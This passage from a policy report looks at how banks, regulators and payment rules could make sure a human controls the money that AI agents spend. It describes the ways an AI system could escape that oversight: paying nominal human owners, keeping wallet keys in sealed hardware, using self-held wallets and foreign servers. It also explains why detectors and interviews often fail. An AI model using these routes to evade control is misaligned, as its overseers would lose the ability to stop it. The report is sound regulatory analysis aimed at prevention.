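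The schemes may become easier to combine. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make their protocols compatible, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026). But *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. A legislature should therefore specify what a record of delegation must contain and let companies choose the protocol.

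### Know your agent

Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, asks in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) who or what is on the other end when an agent starts a transaction. "Know your agent" checks like those described earlier are meant to answer this. Birch divides the problem into three questions for a shop: which agent this is, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to do this.

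Registering an agent with a card network identifies only the agent. Mastercard requires agents to register before they can use Agent Pay, and Visa keeps a directory of agents. Birch objects that neither provides legally recognised proof, usable outside the network, of who is behind the agent and what they authorised.

A 2026 note from the International Monetary Fund proposes giving financial bots verifiable identities linked to legal entities. A bank or court could start its inquiries with the linked entity, but that entity may be a shell company. Birch says that when the chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". The bank would have verified the agent and the mandate, but not whether any human was in charge. It would still have to look for the company's beneficial owner, and an AI system complicates that search.

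*Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that an agent may rely on a model from one company and a wallet from another, and then hire further agents. The bank would have to know whether each step in this chain stayed within the original owner's instructions. AP2 does not yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the grocery agent hired a second agent to find bargains, AP2 would offer no standard way to show that the shopper's authority extended to the second agent.

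*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes four layers for an agent's identity: a fingerprint of the underlying model, a record of how the agent normally behaves, a key that identifies the agent, and a time-limited delegation that ties its actions to a responsible human. A sudden departure from the agent's normal behavior may reveal that someone has swapped the model.

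The layers for the model and its behaviour could help a bank that approved one agent and later finds a different one using the account. The delegation layer adds little for account 4, because it would name the man as the responsible human.

### Proving that there is a unique person behind an agent

A personhood credential is a narrower proof. An issuer gives one to an applicant after checking that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. The holder can then prove that they are a unique person without revealing their name. An agent could pass this proof to a shop to show that it is acting for a person.

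Such a credential would be most useful against one operator running many agents. Ramil and colleagues warn that copying an agent costs almost nothing, so one attacker can pose as thousands of independent customers. If each customer needed a separate human, the attacker would have to recruit thousands of people. At $300 a month each, a thousand nominal owners would cost $300,000 a month. This wouldn't stop a well-funded operation, but it would make a large one expensive, and any of the thousand owners might talk to the police.

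A personhood credential is a poor basis for liability because it hides the person's name. A digital identity document can establish who the person is, and the European Union is preparing wallets for such documents. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, a European project on these wallets, see the wallets as a basis for trust in agents' purchases. The holder need not reveal everything. Birch suggests that a shop may only need to know that the customer is real, is over 18 and agreed to the purchase.

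But the man in account 4 can pass either check honestly, because he is real, unique and over 18. The checks establish that he exists without establishing what he decides. A fresh face scan for each new mandate would at least show that he was present, so he couldn't sell his credential once and then do nothing more.

### Making mandates compulsory

If a law barred banks and shops from accepting an agent's payment without a valid mandate from an identified person, it would affect the five accounts as follows.

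| Account | Could it supply a valid mandate? | What the mandate would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Shopper approves every basket | Yes, for each basket | Whether the shopper looked at the basket |
| 2. Agent buys groceries for up to $200 a week | Yes, with a new one each week | Who keeps the running total |
| 3. Agent runs a firm's $50,000 account | Yes, with a budget and a list of suppliers | Whether the owner checks the results |
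| 4. Man paid $300 a month has handed over the login | Yes | Whether he chose the limits or just approved them |
| 5. Only a running program has the wallet's key | No, unless a person signs for it | Whether that person would be in charge |

If enough shops could read mandates, the law would improve the records for accounts 1 to 3 without burdening their owners much. It would also give agents a reason to pose as human shoppers, so banks would have to enforce the law through the cards and tokens that agents use.

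The requirement would shut out only account 5. Its program can sign payments with the wallet's key, but it has no user credential, and no trusted company vouches that a person agreed. Liability law determines who bears the loss if a shop accepts its money anyway. The program could still buy from sellers outside the law's reach that accept x402 payments without a mandate. To buy from everyone else, it would need a person with a verified identity to sign its mandates, whom it could hire for $300 a month.

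## Finding accounts whose named owner is not in charge

The man in account 4 can pass identity checks and sign valid mandates, so a bank that wants to find him has to look at how the account is used and what he knows about it. Banks and investigators have decades of experience with people who front for other people, and their record suggests they would struggle to find people who front for an AI system.

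### Companies sold without questions

In 2010 and 2011, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to find out how hard it was to buy a company that nobody could trace to its owner. In *Global Shell Games*, they report on 7,466 emails that they sent to 3,773 firms, in 182 countries, that set up companies for clients. The emails came from 21 invented consultants, who wanted confidentiality and asked what identity documents they would need. FATF's standards require that the authorities be able to find a company's real owner. The researchers argue that this works only if the firm that sets up the company collects proof of identity.

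Only about a quarter of the replies met the standard by asking for a certified copy of a photo identity document. Another quarter asked for weaker proof, 22% asked for no documents, and the rest turned the customer away.

The researchers also varied the emails at random. Some consultants came from countries with little corruption, such as Sweden. Others gave blatant warning signs, like the adviser on government procurement in Uzbekistan who wanted secrecy "in case of any complications down the road". The suspicious consultants got fewer replies, but the firms that did reply were less likely to ask them for certified documents, which suggests that warning signs do little good when the people who see them have no reason to act.

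The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails that produced an offer that required no documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share whose replies met the standard in full fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the decline may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement.

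A firm that asks for documents can still sell secrecy. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a study for the World Bank and the United Nations, searched the replies to about 20,000 such enquiries for offers of a nominee, which the researchers had never requested. It reports that 14% of willing firms' replies offered one, but that count includes 75 replies that mentioned nominees while refusing the customer. Without them, the share is about 12%. Most of the offers came from firms that did ask for the owner's identification.

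Some firms sold something very close to account 4. One offered ready-made companies with a nominee and a bank account already in place, and promised to send the buyer the user name and password. Nielson and Sharman point out that the bank's check is correct when such an account opens but becomes wrong when the buyer takes over.

Professional nominees leave a trace because they use the same name repeatedly. One nominee in Cyprus fronted for the UK company linked to the ammonium nitrate that exploded in Beirut in 2020. A public database listed her as an officer of at least 159 companies. A search for repeated names would find her quickly, but it would miss someone who has lent their name only once.

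### Money mules

Money mules, who let criminals move money through their bank accounts, have more in common with the man in account 4. Recruiters do not seem to have trouble finding candidates. They have approached almost half of young adults, according to The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026). *BioCatch reports rising mule activity in US, social engineering fraud in Spain* (McConvey, 2026) covers similar findings from the United States, though BioCatch sells fraud detection and has a commercial interest in the problem. Indian authorities have identified about 2.74 million mule accounts, according to ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026).

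Meeting the customer in person does not solve the problem. Prosecutors say a crew in the Bronx recruited homeless people and walked them into bank branches to open accounts, so the staff saw real customers (Pape, 2026, *How a $10M check-fraud ring in Bronx exploited the homeless*). *A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) describes a Florida ring that drilled its recruits to avoid setting off the banks' alerts. Nominal owners may therefore give rehearsed answers when interviewed about their accounts.

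The Indian figure shows that banks and police can find many nominal owners. But mule accounts often receive stolen money, and a victim who complains gives the bank a payment to trace. Account 4 may never prompt a complaint, because if the AI system earns its money honestly and pays its bills, the only thing wrong with the account is that the AI system runs it instead of the named owner.

### Signs that an AI system runs the account

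KPMG's *Your money, their agent* lists nine warning signs for accounts that agents use. They include activity around the clock, one agent credential that opens many accounts, and a burst of payments soon after a customer joins. The signs are poor at finding absent owners, but KPMG wrote the list to catch financial crime and hijacked agents. The table adds two more signs that an investigator might look for.

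| Sign | Why account 4 might show it | Why accounts 2 and 3 might show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity at all hours | The AI system never sleeps | The grocery agent books delivery slots at night, and the firm's agent pays suppliers abroad |
| Payments at regular intervals | The system runs on a schedule | The shopper wants groceries every Monday, and the firm pays its bills every Friday |
| One agent credential on many accounts | One system uses several people's names | Many shoppers use the same provider, and one bookkeeper may run an agent for 40 small firms |
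| A burst of payments after opening | The man opened the account for the system | The shopper or the firm opened the account for the agent |
| The owner cannot explain the payments | The man never sees them | The shopper has forgotten last month's groceries, and the firm's owner has not read the summary |

Detection experts are not optimistic about most of these signs. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about how to find AI systems that operate outside human control. They rate round-the-clock activity as weak evidence because it is easy to mimic. One software engineer thought it would be "futile" to look for differences between agents and people, since both increasingly use the same devices and channels, and suggested watching for suspicious conduct, whether it comes from a person or an agent. A security specialist said that, despite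 years of attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that".

Bollinger and colleagues find internet traffic to the companies that run large AI models a more promising signal. A capable agent has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a few cloud providers, so an AI system that has escaped its owners' control may still be detectable there. But the grocery agent sends its reasoning to the same providers, so a bank can't distinguish the two by this traffic alone. The paper also lists the financial traces of autonomous agents as a subject that still needs research.

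Unusual credentials often have an ordinary explanation, and an agent with permissions that nobody can justify may only be a sign of poor access management. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The agents ran on accounts with far more permissions than any of their tasks needed, because the company's access system had no procedure for giving an agent narrower ones.

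The most useful sign in the table is that the owner cannot explain the payments, because it concerns the person and not the software. It can still flag honest owners. Several of Bollinger's interviewees said that people check an agent's work less as it proves useful, so the owner of account 3 may fail an interview because her agent has worked well for a year and she now checks it less.

### Telling agents from people

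It is easier to detect that software is using an account than to tell whether the account's named owner is in charge. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They trained a classifier on how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. People held keys down longer than agents did and typed with a far less even rhythm.

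The classifier scored 0.999 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.82 when it used only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts. Cloudflare's commercial bot-blocking service, which many websites use, caught only one of the seven agents.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with six agents. With a full record of the visit, the classifier told the agents apart from each other, from people and from ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy. After only three requests to the website, its F1 score was just over 0.6, so a bank that had to decide at login would do much worse than one that could wait.

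Older detectors classify every visitor as either a human or a simple bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that three of the four they tested classified between 30% and 39% of AI agents as human. Detectors with a third category for agents missed none in 22,990 predictions, even when the agents' movements imitated people's. However, these detectors were picking up how the browser-automation software clicks and scrolls, with no trace of the AI model's reasoning, so the result may not hold for agents that use other tools.

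All these tests are also small by a bank's standards. Wang and colleagues recorded 546 human sessions and kept a fifth of the data for testing, or about 109 human sessions. The version of their classifier that used all the data made no mistakes. But by a common rule of thumb, if none of *n* cases goes wrong, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Here that is nearly 3%, which for a bank with ten million human customers would mean up to 300,000 false alarms.

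Even a perfect detector of this kind would not separate account 4 from accounts 2 and 3.

### Telling autonomous agents from prompted ones

A few researchers have tried to find out whether a person is directing an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, which typically wakes them every four hours or more to read and post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at steady intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make the intervals irregular.

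The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Suppose an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the coefficient is about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but a coefficient above 1. Li counted agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those with one above 1 as under human influence.

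By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence and 29.9% were unclear. These figures leave out the 82% of all agents that had posted fewer than five times. Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous to check the method against, so its error rate is unknown. Li found some support for the method after a 44-hour shutdown, when operators had to log their agents in again. The agents with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if people were paying attention to them.

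*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two timing rules to the same group of OpenClaw agents. A rule based mainly on night-time activity and long breaks flagged 8.8% of them as potentially under human control, while one based on the coefficient of variation flagged 20.1% as under human influence.

Better timing rules would not solve the bank's problem, because they detect whether a person started each action, not whether a person controls the account. The shopper with account 2 set up her agent so that she would not have to start each order herself. Because her groceries arrive at almost the same time every Monday, Li's measure would correctly class the agent as autonomous, but she can still cancel it whenever she likes. The AI system behind account 4 might pay bills as they arrive, at irregular intervals, and so look as if a person were prompting it.

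Timing works somewhat better for the simpler question of whether an account belongs to a bot. *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025) sorted about 2.2 million accounts on the Solana blockchain into bots and humans, mostly by how they spaced their transactions. The researchers checked 194 of these labels by hand and found six errors, an accuracy of 96.9%. Three people who traded very fast had been labelled as bots, and three bots that traded slowly and steadily had been labelled as humans. The sample included 97 accounts labelled as bots, so three errors among them would mean that about 25,000 of the 803,136 accounts with that label belong to people.

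### Why rare accounts produce mostly false alarms

False alarms are a much bigger problem when the target is rare. Suppose agents use 100 million accounts and AI systems control 1,000 of them, each with a nominal owner. (This excludes account 5, which has no owner to question.) Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the AI-controlled accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

These numbers are assumptions. Nobody knows how many AI-controlled accounts exist, and Bollinger and colleagues say nobody has confirmed a case of an AI system escaping human control in the sense they study. Without known cases, nobody can measure how many a detector would catch.

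The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 AI-controlled accounts. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, or about 1,000,000, so only about one in 1,050 flagged accounts is AI-controlled.

The bank then interviews every owner it has flagged. If the interview clears 99% of genuine owners, but also half of the nominal owners because they have learnt their answers, 475 nominal owners and about 10,000 genuine ones remain under suspicion. About one in 22 of these suspects is a nominal owner. At half an hour each, the interviews would take about 500,000 hours, or some 280 years of full-time work for one person, and the bank would still miss 525 of the 1,000 accounts.

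The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Nominal owners left | Genuine owners left | Share who are nominal owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 475 | 10,000 | 4.5% |
| Detector catches 100%, not 95% | 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| Interview clears no nominal owners | 950 | 10,000 | 8.7% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1%, not 1% | 475 | 1,000 | 32% |
| AI systems control 10,000 accounts | 4,750 | 10,000 | 32% |
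| AI systems control 100 accounts | 48 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

The share of suspects who are owners in name only depends most on how many accounts AI systems control. While such accounts are rare, the share is almost proportional to their number, and an estimate of that number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The bank cannot change the number, but it can reduce false alarms, which raises the share far more than catching the last 5% of cases would.

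A system that screens cryptocurrency addresses shows what this tradeoff might look like. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (Korolev, 2026) scored 323 million Ethereum addresses by their resemblance to known criminal ones. Flagging the top 1% produced 3.2 million alerts and caught 94% of the known criminal addresses, close to the assumptions above. Flagging only the top 0.01% produced 32,313 alerts and still caught 67%.

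If a detector of AI control could also catch 67% of cases while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of other accounts, the bank would get about 10,700 alerts, including 670 true cases. Before interviewing anyone, it would have found more nominal owners than in the first calculation, and a slightly higher share of its alerts would be correct. This is probably too hopeful, because Korolev's system had thousands of known criminal addresses to learn from.

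The assumption that the interview clears 99% of genuine owners is also optimistic, because the genuine owners whom a detector flags are not a random sample of honest customers. *StableAML* (2026) describes a money-laundering detector that wrongly flagged nine wallets run by arbitrage bots, programs that profit from price differences between markets. A detector of AI control would likewise flag many people like the owner of account 3, whose agents work with little supervision, and these are the genuine owners most likely to do badly in an interview. If the interview cleared only 90% of the genuine owners flagged, about 100,000 would remain alongside the 475 nominal owners, and only about one suspect in 200 would be a true case.

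### Looking where it matters

A bank can improve the odds that an account it flags is AI-controlled by searching fewer accounts. The main worry about AI-controlled money is what an AI system could do with it, so an investigator could start with accounts that have large balances and regular payments for computing power, hired workers or access to AI models. Many honest software companies buy these things too, but far fewer customers buy them than buy everyday goods such as groceries.

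Suppose this narrows the search to 100,000 accounts, including 500 of the 1,000 that AI systems control. With the original detector, the bank gets 475 true alerts and about 995 false ones, so nearly one in three alerts is correct. The bank then interviews fewer than 1,500 people instead of a million, after which about 238 nominal owners and ten genuine owners remain flagged.

With this method, the bank never checks the other 500 AI-controlled accounts. That is acceptable if they hold little money, since an AI system with $200 can't rent much computing power. But one system could control many small accounts, so the bank should also look for links between them.

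Many customers use the same agent provider, so that link alone means little. A stronger sign is 30 apparently unconnected customers using the same individual agent and paying for the same rented server. Links also make interviews more useful. If each nominal owner has a 50% chance of passing, the chance that ten linked owners all pass is about one in 1,000. That chance would be higher if the same party had coached them all, but an interviewer might then notice ten people giving the same answers. The linked accounts may be spread across many banks, which would need a lawful way to compare records.

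### Asking the owner to do something

Someone else can teach an owner what to say in an interview, so a bank learns more by asking the owner to do something that only a person in control would be willing and able to do. For example, the bank could issue a new login in person and ask the owner to run the account for a week without the agent. It could also ask the owner to change the agent's instructions, then check whether the next payments follow them.

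The shopper with account 2 would have to buy her own groceries for a week. The owner of account 3 would be more inconvenienced, but she could pay the urgent bills herself. The man named on account 4 would not know which bills to pay. He could ask for instructions, but whoever or whatever pays him would have to trust him not to keep the money, because he would have the only working login to an account that is legally his.

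Such a request would be far too heavy-handed for a million customers, so it makes sense only after the bank has narrowed its search. The bank should also allow for illness, disability and owners who properly rely on a bookkeeper. An owner who fails once may just need help, so the bank shouldn't close her account after a single failure.

Nobody seems to have measured how well these requests separate genuine owners from nominal ones. A regulator could find out with a version of Findley and colleagues' experiment. With the banks' consent, it could pay volunteers to open accounts, hand them to an agent and follow the agent's instructions when the bank calls. A second group would use agents for their own shopping or business. The regulator could then count how many nominal owners the banks catch and how many genuine owners they wrongly suspect.

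## Reaching wallets that no bank stands behind

Asking the owner to run the account for a week won't work for Account 5, the wallet whose key only a running program has, because there is no owner to ask and no bank to ask them. It is the clearest AI-controlled account of the five, since only the program can sign a payment, but it is also the hardest to reach. A blockchain checks that the right key signed a payment, but not who or what used the key, and nobody asked for documents when the program generated the key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* therefore predicts that agents will start trading with each other on blockchains sooner than in conventional finance, where they would have to pass the checks for opening an account.

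### Who can sign, and who can stop the program

Many agents that use cryptocurrency are under closer control than the program in account 5. A company can keep the key and sign the payments that the agent requests. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that do this for many customers' agents and top up all the wallets from one treasury. Such a company can freeze an agent's money by refusing to sign, much as a bank can freeze an account.

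A person and a program can also share control of a wallet. One common kind has three keys and needs any two of them to sign a payment. Suppose the program has one key, its owner has another and a wallet company has the third. The program and the company can make everyday payments together. If the program misbehaves, the owner and the company can move the money elsewhere, and the program can do nothing with its single key.

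The owner can also keep the money in a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. The owner writes limits into the contract, such as $200 a week for groceries, and can cancel the agent's key at any time. Developers rarely seem to do this. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey with data up to September 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that only 2 of 560 code repositories mentioned either of the two main standards for such wallets. They conclude that agents mostly use ordinary keys or their operator's own wallet.

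Someone who gives an agent an ordinary wallet key can keep a copy. Either the person or the agent can then spend everything, and the person can stop the agent from spending the money only by moving it first.

| Arrangement | Can the program pay on its own? | How could a person stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wallet company has the key | No | The company refuses to sign |
| Any two of three keys can sign | No | The company refuses to sign, or moves the money with the owner |
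| A smart contract limits the program's key | Yes, within the limits | The owner cancels the key |
| The program and a person both have the key | Yes | The person moves the money first |
| Only a program in sealed hardware has the key | Yes | Someone switches off the machine, which may strand the money |

### Proving that nobody has the key

The sealed hardware in the last row is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on X and its own cryptocurrency wallet. Its builders wanted to prove that no human was secretly running it. The proof works like this:

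1. The program starts inside the sealed environment, generates the wallet's key there and never sends it out.
2. The processor issues a signed certificate that contains a hash of all the software it is running.
3. Anyone can rebuild the software from the published code and check that its hash matches the certificate.

If the code has no way to release the key and the hardware works as Intel, its manufacturer, intends, no person can read the key. This is how TEE_HEE's builders could prove that they didn't control its wallet.

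The certificate doesn't prove that the program is free of human influence. Somebody has to read the code to make sure it doesn't send the money to its maker on command. TEE_HEE's language model also ran outside the sealed environment, through a service called OpenRouter that the builders had to trust. Anyone who could alter the model's replies could have steered the program without seeing the key. The builders could also shut down the one machine that ran it, and they programmed it to hand back the passwords to its online accounts after seven days.

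Such a certificate would be very useful to a prosecutor, because it comes close to a signed statement that the account fails the control test. But only a builder who wants publicity has a reason to publish one. A legislature could make better use of the technique by requiring the opposite proof, a certificate showing that the code lets a named person stop the payments and withdraw the money. The program would keep its key, and an outsider could check that somebody had the power to overrule it.

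### Who held Truth Terminal's keys

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI system with a fortune, had much less independence than TEE_HEE. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024 as an AI persona that posts jokes and manifestos on X. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen said he gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer, unconditionally. In October an anonymous account launched GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency named after a meme that Truth Terminal often posted about. Ayrey asked the AI system several times whether it endorsed the coin. Every answer was yes, so he approved a post endorsing it.

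Speculators then sent GOAT and other coins to Ayrey and Truth Terminal, hoping for more publicity. Walker gives two figures for the 2025 peak in Truth Terminal's holdings, about $50 million and $66 million.

Ayrey had the keys to the wallet. He wrote in 2024 that it "is managed by me" and would pass to a trust or similar legal entity, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. Nous Research says that the AI system, Truth Terminal, also had the keys, while IQ.wiki says that it could only produce text and memes, so it couldn't trade. Either way, Ayrey could have spent the money without the AI system's involvement.

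In early 2025 Ayrey set up the Truth Collective, which is to become a non-profit that owns the wallets until the law allows AI systems to own property. He says he wants Truth Terminal to "own itself". For now, this looks like human control under the draft clause, provided that Ayrey reviews the payments and can refuse the AI system's requests. That could change if the non-profit's rules obliged its directors to carry out those requests, because they would then be owners in name only, like the man in account 4.

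People had a financial reason to believe that Truth Terminal was independent. Hoang (2024) reported in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* that GOAT lost half its value in a day when buyers began to suspect that a human was running the account on X. If buyers pay more for a coin because no human seems to be in charge, its promoters will tend to exaggerate the AI's independence. A regulator who hears that an AI system controls a fortune should therefore find out who has the key before believing it.

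### What a program can buy with x402

A wallet is useful to a program only if someone accepts payment from it. The payment method x402, described earlier, lets a program pay for web services in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The program signs an authorisation for a fixed amount. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, so the program needs only the stablecoins. Ling and colleagues point out that the blockchain does not record who controls the paying wallet.

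Estimates of how much money moves through x402 differ enormously. Ling and colleagues counted payments on Base, and Shen and colleagues examined a single contract that handles some of them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total since x402 launched. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) has the widest count, covering every payment of the same technical type on five networks.

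| Source | Period | Payments | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Shen and colleagues | November 2025 to August 2026 | 432,913 | $130,171 |
| Bitquery | August 2026 alone | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Very little of the $2.59 billion came from agents. Other businesses use the same kind of signed authorisation, and 88% of the money went through one contract that moves stablecoins between networks. The remaining $317 million still includes ordinary people's payments and deposits at a trading venue. Bitquery puts the agents' share at about $57,000. This seems too low, because a stream of one-cent payments on the Polygon network came to that much by itself, and a single wallet on Base spent roughly as much again.

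Many of the smaller payments may not be real purchases either. Ling and colleagues classed 21% of the payments on Base as fictitious because the money returned to the same wallet or moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Some of these could be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping, but they don't show purchases from an outsider. Since facilitators pay the network fees, a seller can inflate its payment count almost for free. The researchers estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees.

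Four Pillars (2026) is more optimistic. According to data it cites from the analytics company Artemis, artificial activity has fallen from about 90% of payments to between 20% and 30%. That is close to the 21% that Ling and colleagues call fictitious, so the two may disagree mostly about how to count payments between linked wallets. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services listed in x402's main catalogue. At most $20.3 million went to independent sellers.

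A program with money in its wallet would currently have few places to spend it. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they belonged to just 811 recipients, only 249 of whom had ever earned $10. About half of the websites still asked for payment when the researchers contacted them. The technology does work at scale, however. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had bought something about three times a second for 52 days, at less than a cent each time. The blockchain doesn't show whether the wallet belongs to a company, or to anyone at all.

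### A registry of agents without their owners

A rule could require every agent with a wallet to appear in a public register, and such a register already exists. *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard launched in January 2026, lists agents on a blockchain so that strangers can find them and look up their records. Each agent gets a digital token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to contact it. Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can transfer ownership. The standard also records customers' ratings and independent checks of the agent's work. Its text leaves payments out of scope, although Mao and colleagues write that ERC-8004 sets spending limits.

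This register lists the owner as a wallet address, not a named person. A program with its own key could presumably register itself and hold the token, and the register would then list it as its own owner.

Shen and colleagues report that the register had 530,266 entries on 16 networks by September 2026. Most are probably not working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked the three largest networks up to May and found that only 3% to 15% of the entries had a valid file and a live service. The ratings are also unreliable, since between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, behaved like coordinated fakes, and it typically costs less than six cents to invent or ruin a reputation.

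A legislature could copy the format and add the missing verified person or organisation behind each entry. But this would be a liable-principal requirement, and the program in account 5 would have no reason to comply unless businesses refused to deal with unregistered wallets.

### Where a rule could reach the money

FATF's standards mostly place duties on businesses, not on people who have self-held wallets, which FATF calls "unhosted". According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), the standards don't explicitly cover payments between two self-held wallets, with exceptions such as sanctions. The report advises countries to find out as best they can how much money moves this way and to take measures in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't call for a ban on the wallets. In July FATF (2026) listed self-held wallets among its priorities. It also reported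 that countries that prohibit cryptocurrency businesses have trouble finding and punishing the ones that operate anyway, which suggests that a ban on self-held wallets would also be hard to enforce.

**Exchanges** are the easiest businesses to regulate because they already have to identify their customers. Of the jurisdictions that FATF surveyed, 83% have passed laws on the "travel rule", which requires an exchange to pass on details of a transfer's sender and recipient. Singapore goes further and expects exchanges to allow transfers only to and from a customer's own self-held wallet, after verifying that the customer owns it. The program in account 5 has no exchange account, so it could not cash out through one itself. But it could pay someone who has an account to claim the wallet, and if the exchange asked for proof of ownership, the program could sign a message with the wallet's key.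 A program that earns stablecoins and spends them on servers may never need an exchange.

**Stablecoin issuers** have more direct power. The companies behind USDC and USDT, two of the main digital dollars, can program their coins' smart contracts to block a wallet. This would work even against a program with its key in sealed hardware, because the coins would no longer move when the program signed. FATF recommends that countries consider requiring issuers to keep this ability. It also suggests considering allow-lists, under which only approved wallets can use a coin. An allow-list with a verified person behind every wallet would shut account 5 out of that coin completely, but it would also end the anonymity that some honest users value.

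Blocking individual wallets is less drastic, but someone first has to find the right one, and the program could switch to another currency before that happens. FATF notes that freezes of USDT may encourage sanctioned Iranian groups to move towards coins such as DAI, which have no freeze function. It has also warned that a financial group with criminal links was developing a stablecoin designed to resist freezing. Such coins are a minority for now. About 90% of stablecoins had a central operator in mid-2025, and a program that avoided those would have fewer sellers to choose from.

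FATF's standards cover wallet companies that keep customers' keys or transfer money for customers, but not companies that only make wallet software or hardware. A rule could therefore require the covered companies to identify a responsible person for each agent and freeze the agent's money on request. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against a program that generates its own key.

Facilitators could be a more practical target, at least while there are few of them. Ling and colleagues identified 30 on Base, and Bitquery found that 20 wallets funded from a single source submitted nine in ten payments there. A regulator could require facilitators to refuse payments without a mandate from an identified person. But Bitquery couldn't work out who runs those 20 wallets, and a program that could pay its own network fees wouldn't need a facilitator.

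**Merchants** are the last place to apply a rule, and perhaps the best place to address the danger that motivates it. A program needs computing power to keep running, and that power comes from a machine somebody owns. If companies that rent out servers had to identify a responsible customer and reject payments from anonymous wallets, account 5 would be much less useful, even if nobody could freeze it. These companies have premises and bank accounts, so a regulator can find them. A small seller of data who earns $2.50 a month, the median on Base in August, is hardly worth regulating. The rule's main weakness is that the program could rent from a company in a country without it, or hire a person to rent the server in their own name.

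### Code that nobody can own

US courts have considered how to treat software that no one seems to control. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), six cryptocurrency users challenged sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In 2020, its developers had given up the power to change many of the smart contracts it ran on, and after that nobody could alter those contracts or stop anyone from using them.

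The sanctions law let the government block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. An owner can normally stop other people from using their property, and no one could do that with these contracts. The Treasury therefore had no power to block them, and it lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

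The law may still be able to reach the money in account 5, because the ruling concerned the smart contracts that moved the coins, not the coins. Whoever has the key to a wallet can keep everyone else out, so a person can own the coins in it, even if nobody does at present. Circle, the company that issues USDC, froze USDC at the sanctioned addresses soon after the Treasury acted, although no one could switch off the contracts. The program in account 5 is also easier to stop than Tornado Cash, because a large language model is far too big to run inside a smart contract and has to run on a server that someone owns.

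The other half of the statute is harder to apply, because it requires some foreign country or national to have an interest in the property, and a program is neither. If no person has any claim to the wallet, the power may not apply. A drafter should therefore authorise action against the money itself, without requiring the government to name an owner first.

### An organisation that said it was only code

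In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the software did have people behind it. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote with digital tokens on how to run a set of smart contracts. Two founders ran a trading platform through a company until 2021, when they handed control of the platform to a DAO and told members that this would help protect it from regulators. The commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform.

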